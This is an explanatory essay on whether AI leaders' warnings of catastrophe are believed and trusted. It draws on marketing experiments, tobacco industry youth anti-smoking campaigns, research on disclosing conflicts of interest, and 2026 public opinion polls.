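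The defence is hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* (2026) asked what evidence would justify more capable models, what findings would trigger a slowdown and who would check. A lab could answer by publishing a stopping condition in advance and letting an outside body decide when it is met. The February change to Anthropic's policy counts against Anthropic, because a company that can drop a commitment when it becomes inconvenient has not really accepted a test.

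A careful lab's effect on competitors is easier to observe. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's access for evaluators is what the defence predicts. A careful lab should also have fewer serious accidents than its competitors, but the summer's break-ins involved both Anthropic and OpenAI. Counting accidents could mislead, though, because a lab that looks harder for them will find more.

Finally, a careful lab should sometimes accept a commercial loss for the sake of safety. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic has said it will "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". The best test of that commitment would be whether Anthropic holds back a model after a competitor has released a similar one.

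### People who paid a price to speak

Some people have given up money or a job to warn about AI, which makes their sincerity easier to believe than that of an executive who warns and keeps both. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, while the company was preparing to list at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. He still owned OpenAI shares, so criticizing that company also went against his financial interests. Effron and Miller (2015) found that people who have suffered for a misdeed seem less hypocritical when they advise others against it. That may help the credibility of former lab employees, who helped build the technology they warn about.

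Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. He has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. He gave up little by leaving, since he was 75 and had a long, successful career behind him. But leaving removed an obvious reason to doubt him, because he no longer had an employer to promote or protect. He also said at the time that Google had acted very responsibly, so his warning was about the technology more than the company.

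Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk. He left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly, and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He believed that refusing would cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his wealth. He kept them because OpenAI said, after journalists revealed the terms, that it would not take back former employees' vested shares. His refusal is still strong evidence of sincerity, because he expected to lose the money.

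How much people gave up to warn about AI had little to do with how many people they reached. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon drew more than 100 million. Lichtenberg (2026) suggests in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that public anger about data centres had prepared people for Coxon's message. Coxon's larger audience therefore does not show that he was more credible than Leike or Hinton.

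On 9 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found they had broken its rules on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers rejected this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

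Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. The researchers' loss of their jobs is weaker evidence of sincerity than Kokotajlo's refusal, because it is unclear whether they knew they were risking them. The dispute matters more for trust in Altman. If Korbak is right, OpenAI punished the kind of openness that Altman had promised outside evaluators less than a month earlier, but if the company is right, it enforced an ordinary rule. Outsiders cannot tell which without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed.

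## When audiences distrust a company's warning about its own product

Many people who hear Amodei or Altman describe the dangers of AI know little about either man except that he runs a company. How they take the warning depends partly on whether they think the company loses anything by giving it. Marketing researchers have tested how people respond when a brewer, a cigarette maker or an oil company supports a good cause. None of their experiments used an AI company, so applying the results to AI companies is an inference.

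### A brewer's warning about drink-driving

In 2004 Lisa Szykman, Paul Bloom and Jennifer Blazing published two experiments with an advertisement against drink-driving. Some people saw it as a message from Mothers Against Drunk Driving, a non-profit group, and others saw it as a message from Budweiser. People tended to think Mothers Against Drunk Driving wanted to help society, but they suspected Budweiser of wanting to help itself. Yet the advertisement did not change people's attitude to either sponsor.

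Budweiser got no credit for the warning, but the suspicion did the brand no measurable harm. Most Americans already have an opinion of Budweiser, and one advertisement may not be enough to change it. The experiments are also a poor guide to whether people will believe a warning, because hardly anyone doubts that drink-driving is dangerous. Many people are skeptical that AI could take over the internet, so their belief in that warning could depend more on who gives it.

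### Good works that damage a reputation

Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz (2006), in *The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Activities on Companies*, studied companies that people already disliked. In their first experiment, 128 students read about Zenet, an invented Belgian cigarette maker. One group read only a description of the company. The others also read that it supported either cancer charities or environmental groups. This information came from either Zenet's own advertising or an independent organisation that rates companies.

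A second experiment, with 124 students, used Exxon, which the researchers described as the worst oil company for the environment. This time the neutral source was a newspaper article. Zenet's business harmed the cancer cause and was unrelated to the environmental one, while the reverse was true for Exxon. Students rated the companies from 1 to 7.

| What students read | Zenet | Exxon |
|---|---|---|
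| Nothing about good works | 3.27 | 3.24 |
| Support for a cause its business harms, from its own advertising | 2.31 | 2.03 |
| Support for a cause its business harms, from a neutral source | 3.45 | 3.12 |
| Support for an unrelated cause, from its own advertising | 3.46 | 3.61 |
| Support for an unrelated cause, from a neutral source | 4.38 | 5.13 |

Students rated a company higher for its good works only if the cause was unrelated to its business and someone other than the company reported the work. When the company advertised its support for a cause that its business harmed, they thought worse of it than if they had heard nothing. The other two combinations made no significant difference.

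In a third experiment, 139 students read about either Zenet or a nicotine patch maker with a good reputation. All but the control groups learned from the company's advertising that it supported cancer charities. Zenet's rating was 3.27 in the control group, 1.63 when it gave $2.1 million and spent $18.3 million advertising the gift, and 4.17 when those amounts were swapped. The patch maker's ratings followed the same pattern despite its good reputation, at 5.65, 4.21 and 6.30.

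Students in all three experiments were nearly certain that the company wanted to improve its image, with average scores above 6 out of 7. This suspicion was about equally strong whether the good works helped or hurt the company's ratings, so it does not explain the difference. Students' belief that the company also cared about the cause did vary. Yoon and colleagues found that perceived sincerity accounted for 37 percent of the effect of the information's source in the first experiment and 51 percent in the second. But students rated the company before they judged its motives, so some may have called it insincere because they already disliked it.

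The students also found the information about the donations equally believable no matter who supplied it. They could believe what the company said and still think less of the company for saying it, as Marta, the imaginary hospital pharmacist, believes Amodei's forecast but trusts him less. But a claim about a donation is easier to accept than a forecast of disaster.

The groups had only about 25 students each, and Yoon and colleagues deliberately made the companies' behaviour more clear-cut than it usually is. Later research gives mixed support. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *A Study on the Interaction between Corporate Reputation and Negativity Framing*, also found that companies with low reputations did better with causes far from their business. However, in a much larger experiment, with 1,717 people and 71 companies, news of good works made companies with bad reputations more credible,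 but not those with good ones. The damage in the table therefore probably depends on people noticing the conflict between the cause and the business.

### When it helps to admit a commercial motive

If people resent a hidden motive more than a selfish one, a company can protect itself by being open about its motives. According to *Coming Clean* (Coppock, 2003), Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier tested this on 160 students at a university on the American West Coast. The students read about unnamed companies that sold baby food, software, sportswear or health insurance and had started programmes to help society.

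In one scenario, a software company paid its employees to teach people to use computers. In one version, the company said only that it hoped to relieve a major social problem. In another, it admitted that it also hoped to expand the market for its software. Students said why they thought the company had started the programme and rated the company from 1 to 7 on qualities such as trustworthiness and sincerity.

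When the commercial benefit was easy to see, companies that kept quiet about it scored lower, while companies that admitted it did not, because admitting it removed a suspicion people already had. Among students who had not noticed the benefit, companies that admitted it scored worse than companies that kept quiet, because the admission gave these students a reason for suspicion.

Whether a company should admit its motive therefore depends on its audience. Suppose the admission raises trust by half a point among people who already suspect the motive and lowers it by a full point among everyone else. It then raises average trust only if more than two-thirds of the audience is already suspicious. Policy specialists have heard the accusation of regulatory capture many times, so they should respond well to Amodei's remark in November that Anthropic's safety strategy works better if the company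 leads the field. The remark might hurt him with people who had never thought about the accusation.

The companies in Forehand and Grier's study admitted that they would profit from doing good, but not that their products were dangerous. Admitting danger is the more unusual part of what AI leaders say.

### Cigarette companies' campaigns against teenage smoking

The closest real case is the cigarette industry's advertising against teenage smoking. Philip Morris ran a national television campaign called "Think. Don't Smoke" from 1998 to 2002, and other industry advertisements encouraged parents to talk to their children about smoking.

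Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2006) studied tobacco companies' televised smoking-prevention advertisements by combining television ratings from 75 American media markets with school surveys of 103,172 students. The advertisements aimed at young people had little relation to their beliefs about smoking or to whether they smoked. Those aimed at parents seemed to do harm among students in grades 10 and 12, mostly aged 15 to 18. For each additional viewing of these advertisements over four months, the odds that a student had smoked in the past 30 days were 12 percent higher, and the odds of seeing smoking as harmful were 7 percent lower. If 20 percent of students smoked, 12 percent higher odds would mean about 21.9 percent did.

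The difference per advertisement is small, but a campaign shows its advertisements many times. The researchers adjusted for local tobacco policies and other anti-smoking advertising. However, the advertisements were not assigned to places at random, so other differences between the places could explain part of the link.

Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, followed 16,327 young people through three surveys. They compared Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign with "truth", a campaign by the non-profit American Legacy Foundation that attacked the tobacco industry's marketing. Among young people who had not intended to smoke soon, those who often recalled seeing "Think. Don't Smoke" had 76 percent higher odds of developing that intention than those who rarely or never did. Frequent recall of "truth"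 was associated with 52 percent lower odds.

However, the Philip Morris campaign had no significant link with starting to smoke. Among young people at low risk of smoking, those who recalled it often were more likely to accept that smoking kills one in three people who take it up by 18. So the company's message may have convinced some teenagers who were already unlikely to smoke. One of the paper's authors worked for the foundation behind "truth", so the researchers had a conflict of interest too.

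An experiment is better evidence of cause, since teenagers who remember an advertisement may differ from those who don't. Henriksen, Dauphinee and colleagues (2006), in *Industry sponsored anti-smoking ads and adolescent reactance*, randomly assigned 832 pupils at a Californian high school to watch one of three sets of five advertisements. The first set warned against smoking and came from the cigarette makers Philip Morris or Lorillard. The second also warned against smoking but came from the American Legacy Foundation, and the third was about drink-driving. Pupils liked the cigarette companies' advertisements less than the foundation's. No set changed how many intended to smoke, but pupils who saw the companies' advertisements had a better opinion of tobacco companies afterwards.

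This is the reverse of what happened to Zenet, whose rating fell when it advertised its support for cancer charities. The students in Yoon and colleagues' study read a short text that put the company's business and its charity side by side. The pupils in California watched ordinary television advertisements, which may have given them less reason to think about a cigarette company's motives. If so, a company gains most from warning people when they are not thinking about its motives. *Big Surprise* (2023), by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, cites another study in which young people who recalled the Philip Morris campaign also had warmer views of cigarette companies, and those views grew warmer still after the campaign ended.

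Internal documents show that the companies wanted this kind of result. Anne Landman, Pamela Ling and Stanton Glantz analysed nearly 500 of them, which had become public through lawsuits in the 1990s, and UCSF's *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* (2002) summarises their findings. In a 1991 document, Philip Morris said it would judge its youth programmes by whether legislators introduced and passed fewer restrictions on its sales and marketing. It also listed "passage of legislation favorable to the industry" as a sign of success. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, had its lobbyists rate the programmes as a legislative tool.

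The researchers found no evidence that any company had checked whether the programmes reduced smoking, or that the programmes ever mentioned addiction or other dangers. The programmes often presented smoking as a choice for adults, which could make it more attractive to teenagers who wanted to seem grown-up. HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking* quotes Wakefield and colleagues on the trial testimony of Carolyn Levy, who directed Philip Morris's youth programmes. She admitted that the programmes aimed to delay smoking until age 18, whereas public health campaigns try to stop people from ever starting.

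When the American Legacy Foundation demanded in 2002 that Philip Morris withdraw its advertisements against teen smoking, Howard Willard, the company's senior vice president for youth smoking prevention, said he was confident that they clearly told children not to smoke (reported in Lawrence Journal-World's *Philip Morris campaign against teen smoking backfires, study finds*). In the more recent *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?*, however, a Philip Morris advertisement ranked among the least effective that participants saw.

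The AI leaders' warnings differ from the tobacco case in two ways, although some critics will see the same strategy in both. The cigarette companies left out the harm their products did, while Amodei and Altman describe the harm AI could do. The tobacco documents also showed that the companies' private aims were more cynical than their public ones, whereas Coxon said many executives at the AI labs sound more worried in private than in the press.

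The 1991 document suggests a test. If a lab's warnings and voluntary measures lead to fewer binding rules, and the lab counts this as a success, it is using them as Philip Morris used its youth programmes. Anthropic's draft federal bill and OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047 are reasons to apply the test, but neither shows how the companies judge their own warnings. The public learned what Philip Morris thought only because courts made it hand over its files.

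### Why disclosing a conflict of interest is not enough

The head of an AI lab could tell the public exactly how he profits from AI and let listeners allow for it. Financial analysts and medical researchers often have to make similar disclosures. This works only if listeners know how much to discount what he says, and if disclosing his interest doesn't change his advice. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested both conditions in an experiment published in 2005. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail.

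The researchers asked 147 students to play either advisers or estimators. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in each of six jars after seeing the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and they earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and gave the estimator a written suggestion.

Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, and the estimators knew this. The other advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Half of these groups had no disclosure. In the other half, a note in large bold type under the suggestion disclosed how the adviser was paid. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

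| Average per jar | Shared interest, disclosed | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

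Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00. Estimators trusted the advice less, but the average gap between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50, too little to offset the extra exaggeration. Their guesses became less accurate and they earned about a fifth less, though the fall in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

Cain gives two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers who expect listeners to discount what they say may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel freer to mislead people who have been warned, an effect he calls moral licensing. Estimators find it hard to ignore a number they have seen, even if they know that the person who gave it wants to mislead them.

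A flaw in the experiment was that students tended to underestimate the jars' value, so inflated advice could push them closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess of $18.14 was almost exactly right, and the errors came from individual guesses that were far too high or too low. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the prices of four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers suggested about $204,000 on average when they shared the estimator's interest, $236,000 when they had an undisclosed conflict, and $255,000 when they had to write out a disclosure by hand.

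*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reported the work on house prices, and Sunita Sah repeated the main experiment in 2019. In both studies, advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose a conflict of interest, and disclosure had little or no effect on how much estimators discounted the advice. When Sah combined the two studies, estimators were financially worse off with disclosure.

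But the effect of disclosure on advisers depends on the setting. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can reduce bias where advisers think the norm is to put clients first, because it reminds them of that norm, but can increase bias where they think the norm is to look after themselves. Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars again, but with advisers who had a reputation to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make bias worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients.

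Other researchers have found that people often ignore disclosures. *Study* (Maderer, 2019) reports that disclosed conflicts of interest made no difference to how expert reviewers judged papers submitted to a medical journal. A disclosure can even make a speaker more persuasive. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018), which studied blogs, found that readers can take a disclosed conflict as a sign of expertise. This could also happen with AI developers, because saying "I build these systems" discloses both a conflict of interest and a qualification.

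Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. But doctors with ties to drug companies are often biased without knowing it, and the same could be true of AI executives.

Listeners who learn that an AI leader owns a valuable stake in his company, as Amodei does in Anthropic, do not know which way to adjust for any bias. He may be overstating the danger if fear attracts investors, or understating it if fear drives customers away. The students with the coin jars, by contrast, knew to adjust downwards because they knew that a conflicted adviser wanted a high guess.

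### Which conditions AI companies meet

| What made a difference | Effect on the company | Whether AI labs meet the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Its own business adds to the problem | Advertising its concern lowered its rating | Yes, all of them |
| A neutral source reports what it does | The damage disappeared | Partly, where outside evaluators can publish |
| It spends far more on the problem than on publicity | Its rating rose | Unknown |
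| It admits what it gains | This protected it among people who already suspected the motive, but hurt it among others | Partly, since some leaders have done so |

Every frontier lab meets the condition that most harmed Zenet and Exxon, and most AI warnings reach the public in executives' own words. Outside evaluators based at Anthropic could serve as the neutral source, but they would help only if the public sees them as independent, which is less likely if the labs pay them.

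The spending condition is harder to apply to an AI lab than to a cigarette maker, because much of a lab's safety work also improves its products. Customers want a model that follows instructions, so a lab could report a large safety budget without giving up much, whereas a cigarette maker that donates to a cancer charity no longer has the money. Delaying a release or pausing training is closer to that donation, because the lab loses time and sales.

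People may also judge a warning differently from a good deed. In *Corporate Sponsorships of Philanthropic Activities*, which reports four laboratory studies, companies seemed less socially responsible when they advertised a message about a social issue than when they ran promotions for a cause. The messages made people think harder about the company. Amodei's essays are closer to these messages than to the promotions, and his audience was already arguing about his motives when he published them. He is therefore less likely than Philip Morris to win goodwill from people who haven't thought about why he is speaking.

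Most of these studies measured what people thought of the company, not whether they believed in the danger. The tobacco surveys did measure belief, but the companies' advertisements avoided discussing disease, so their failure is weak evidence about a warning as explicit as Amodei's. His forecast could convince people that AI is dangerous even if it doesn't help Anthropic's reputation.

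## What the public believes about the warnings and the people who give them

The London pollster Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico over three days, starting on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). About half of respondents said that AI leaders who warn the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26 percent said the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Public First is a different organisation from Public First Action, the American political group that Anthropic funds.

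About half as many people chose the advertising explanation as chose sincerity. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, called the sceptics "a loud minority" and concluded that the public mostly believes what the leaders say. But people could say that Amodei believes his warnings and still think that the warnings are mistaken or that he is wrong to keep building AI. Neither reported answer mentions regulatory capture, so people who suspect the warnings are a bid for favourable rules could have given any answer.

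Public First also asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Seventeen percent were almost certain that it could, 20 percent called the risk significant, 26 percent called it moderate, and 22 percent thought it very small or absent. In total, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk, while about half thought the leaders were sincere. So at least about one in eight Americans saw such a risk but did not call the leaders sincere.

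### Fear of AI and distrust of its makers

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It also found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none, while 3 percent trusted them a lot.

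The 73 percent of Americans who are concerned and the 74 percent who are distrustful add up to 147 percent, so at least 47 percent must be both. This overlapping group shares the combination of views that Marta, the imaginary hospital pharmacist, reached after reading Amodei's essay.

Combining the two polls gives only a rough estimate, because the pollsters used different samples and questions. If about half of Americans think the leaders mean their warnings and only 24 percent trust the leaders, at least a quarter think the leaders are sincere but don't trust them. These people may doubt the leaders' competence or object to what the companies do.

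Another result from Quinnipiac may help explain the distrust. When it asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. People who mainly fear what humans will do with AI have reason to be wary of those who control most of it.

Distrust is also correlated with support for regulation. In Quinnipiac's survey, 86 percent wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. An earlier survey, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), found that people who trusted companies to develop AI safely were less likely to support regulating it, perhaps because they thought the companies could regulate themselves. This correlation doesn't show that distrust increases support for rules, but if it does, an executive who frightens people and loses their trust could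 still get the law he asked for, or a stricter one.

### Whether the warnings caused the fear

Journalists sometimes assume that AI developers' warnings have made the public more anxious. In March, Fortune (2026) described an Anthropic report on how many office tasks AI could already do, and wrote that such warnings had contributed to widespread angst. It cited a February poll in which 56 percent of Americans were anxious about AI's rise. The poll is evidence that many Americans are anxious, but it doesn't show what caused their anxiety.

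The September polls have the same limitation. By the time Public First began its survey, Americans had also heard about Coxon's resignation and the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in could have caused both Amodei's warning and the public's fear. At least some of the distrust predates the September statements. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 42 percent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33 percent thought they did.

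Polls from before and after September are hard to compare because small changes in wording produce large changes in the answers. Android Central reported a Yahoo/YouGov poll from late October 2025 in which 53 percent of Americans thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. The magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters a similar question between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27 percent thought AI would probably cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

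| Pollster and date | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo, October 2025 | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument, May and June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Public First, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | They are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

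The results in this table probably differ because "concerned", "a moderate risk" and "likely" set different thresholds. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could reasonably accept the first two and reject the third. This explanation is much more likely than a trend in which fear of AI halved over the winter and spring and then more than doubled over the summer.

The same problem affects questions about what to do. Public First found that 48 percent thought AI was good enough already and wanted to pause its development, while 31 percent wanted to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47 percent chose to slow down and only 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. That position is close to what Amodei and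 Altman asked for, but they may have been following public opinion as much as shaping it.

Asking the same question twice is a better test. In both March and September, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or harm in people's daily lives. In September, 53 percent expected more harm, little changed from March, even though the most prominent warnings in the industry's history had come in between. Quinnipiac had already described Americans' views of AI as souring in its March poll. However, the question is about everyday life, so a person could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

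In Britain, by contrast, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern in the same week as the warnings. The rise could reflect the warnings, the news that prompted them or a trend that had begun earlier.

Trippenbach and colleagues examined whether the 2023 extinction statement and other well-known warnings affected internet searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots. People can believe a warning without searching for it, so search data are better evidence of public attention than of belief.

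### Trust in leaders who warn and leaders who reassure

If warning about AI made people trust leaders much less, people should trust the leaders who warn less than the executives who play the danger down. In August 2026, before the coordinated warnings, CNBC and Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) gives the results.

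| Leader | Company | Trust him to act responsibly on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35% |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31% |
| Elon Musk | SpaceXAI | 30% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29% |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | 26% |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24% |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir | 21% |
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 19% |

Huang ranked between Zuckerberg and Pichai. Altman, Musk and Amodei, who had all warned of catastrophe, averaged 28 percent, compared with 30 percent for Nadella, Zuckerberg and Pichai, who mostly had not. The gap is too small to show that years of warnings had raised or lowered young people's trust.

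Amodei's low score is weak evidence that respondents dislike him in particular. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 69 percent did not trust Altman and 70 percent did not trust Musk. For both men, the trust and distrust shares add up to 100 percent, which suggests that respondents could not answer "don't know". Some may never have heard of Amodei, and people with no opinion of a rich executive may well choose "don't trust". The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports that Amodei later called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" rooted in decades of scepticism towards large institutions.

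Many Americans also distrust reassurances about AI. On 10 March 2026 Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that also tests how well political videos win support for Democrats, asked 2,716 Americans about two optimistic claims from leaders in government and the technology industry. In *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, the firm reports that 36 percent trusted the claim that AI would create productivity that benefits everyone, and 56 percent distrusted it. Only 26 percent trusted the claim that AI would not cause widespread job losses, and 67 percent distrusted it.

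These results fit the idea that people discount claims that serve the speaker's interests. But Blue Rose did not ask how much people trusted leaders who said that AI *would* destroy jobs, so its survey cannot show that a warning would have been trusted more. Respondents were also judging politicians and executives together. Many people seem to distrust both the leaders who warn about the danger and those, like Huang, who dismiss it.

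### What people say about Musk's warnings

Between 23 March and 3 April 2026, the political consultancy Slingshot Strategies put spoken, open-ended questions to 1,087 American adults, recorded their answers and sorted them into categories. In one question, described in *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), it quoted Musk's remarks that AI is an existential risk and much more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked whether people trusted him to manage the risks.

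Many respondents found the warnings convincing, but a majority did not trust Musk to manage the danger. Several pointed out, unprompted, that he was building what he warned about. A significant minority thought his intelligence and record made him better placed than most to deal with the danger.

Musk is a poor stand-in for other AI leaders because most Americans already have strong feelings about him. Slingshot Strategies found that people's opinions of his chatbot, Grok, depended more on what they thought of him than on the product. Most respondents knew too little about the AI companies to tell them apart, so people may judge a warning from Amodei or Altman mainly as a warning from "an AI company". In a selection of replies that Slingshot published, one 41-year-old Republican from Colorado said of these companies, "Just because they can with AI doesn't mean they should."

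Anthropic did win praise in the survey from members of both parties for refusing to allow some military uses of its models. Slingshot told respondents that the company had barred the military from using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and that the Department of War had then blacklisted it and signed a deal with OpenAI. A 62-year-old Democrat from Ohio said, "I don't want an AI maker that will bow down to anybody." The consequences Anthropic faced for refusing may have impressed respondents, but many of those who praised it may simply have opposed the use of AI in war.

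### Naming the leaders or describing an incident

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious came closer to testing whether the leaders' warnings persuade people. It ran separate focus groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, in which participants turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August.

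The script was meant to build support for AI safety rules. It began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved on to possible catastrophes and ended with proposals for government action. In the first round, the reason it gave for worrying about catastrophe was that Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

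Between the rounds, more details of the Hugging Face break-in came out. Engagious removed the three men from the script and told the story of the break-in instead. Most participants had not heard it, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a sizeable persuasive effect. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

This is a useful clue, but several things besides the switch from leaders to incident could explain the improvement:

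- The groups were small, and Engagious gave neither the number of participants nor their dial scores.
- It did not assign people at random to hear one script or the other, so the August groups may have been easier to persuade.
- It changed other parts of the script too. It replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber, which had done badly, with the argument that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. The new script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction.
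- News coverage of AI changed between July and late August.

The test also did not isolate the effect of the speakers. A report of something that has happened is usually more convincing than a prediction, whoever makes it. If Engagious had attributed the same forecasts to university professors in July, conservatives might have been just as unmoved. The result shows that three executives' names were not enough to persuade these conservatives, but it does not show that the names did any harm.

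By September, 60 percent of Trump voters in Public First's poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70 percent of Kamala Harris voters. The parties differ more on the pace of development. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

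Engagious' experience goes against some older advice. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) relayed recommendations to cite credible people such as Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Bill Gates, and usually to avoid science fiction. Engagious' more successful script dropped the famous names and mentioned Hollywood, after which participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* themselves. When the older advice was given, nobody could point to an incident like the one at Hugging Face, and none of the three men was running an AI company.

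Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This is perhaps the most awkward result for the AI leaders, since people who worry about jobs or children can want rules without fearing extinction.

### Why belief in extinction rarely becomes a priority

In The Argument's poll, believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have had almost no effect on how much voters cared about it as a political issue. Only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2 percent who thought extinction likely and did name it. About 7 percent of people who expected extinction therefore made AI a top issue, compared with between 5 and 6 percent of everyone else. These numbers are so small that rounding could account for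 the difference.

Jain suggested that the danger seems theoretical to people until they see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. Some respondents may also have said "likely" without thinking much about it, since agreeing with a pollster commits them to nothing. In Blue Rose's January survey, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, although it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year.

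Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages about AI would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. The researchers used these choices to rank all 18 messages.

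Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers suggest that it scored poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be and struggle to care about dangers unlike any they have experienced.

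The method only ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still be convincing. It also doesn't measure belief. A parent might accept that AI could cause extinction and still find a message about her son's chatbot more likely to make her write to Congress. The researchers finished their work before the Hugging Face break-in. Most of them worked for organisations that wanted to mobilise the public, so they had a practical interest in finding a message that worked.

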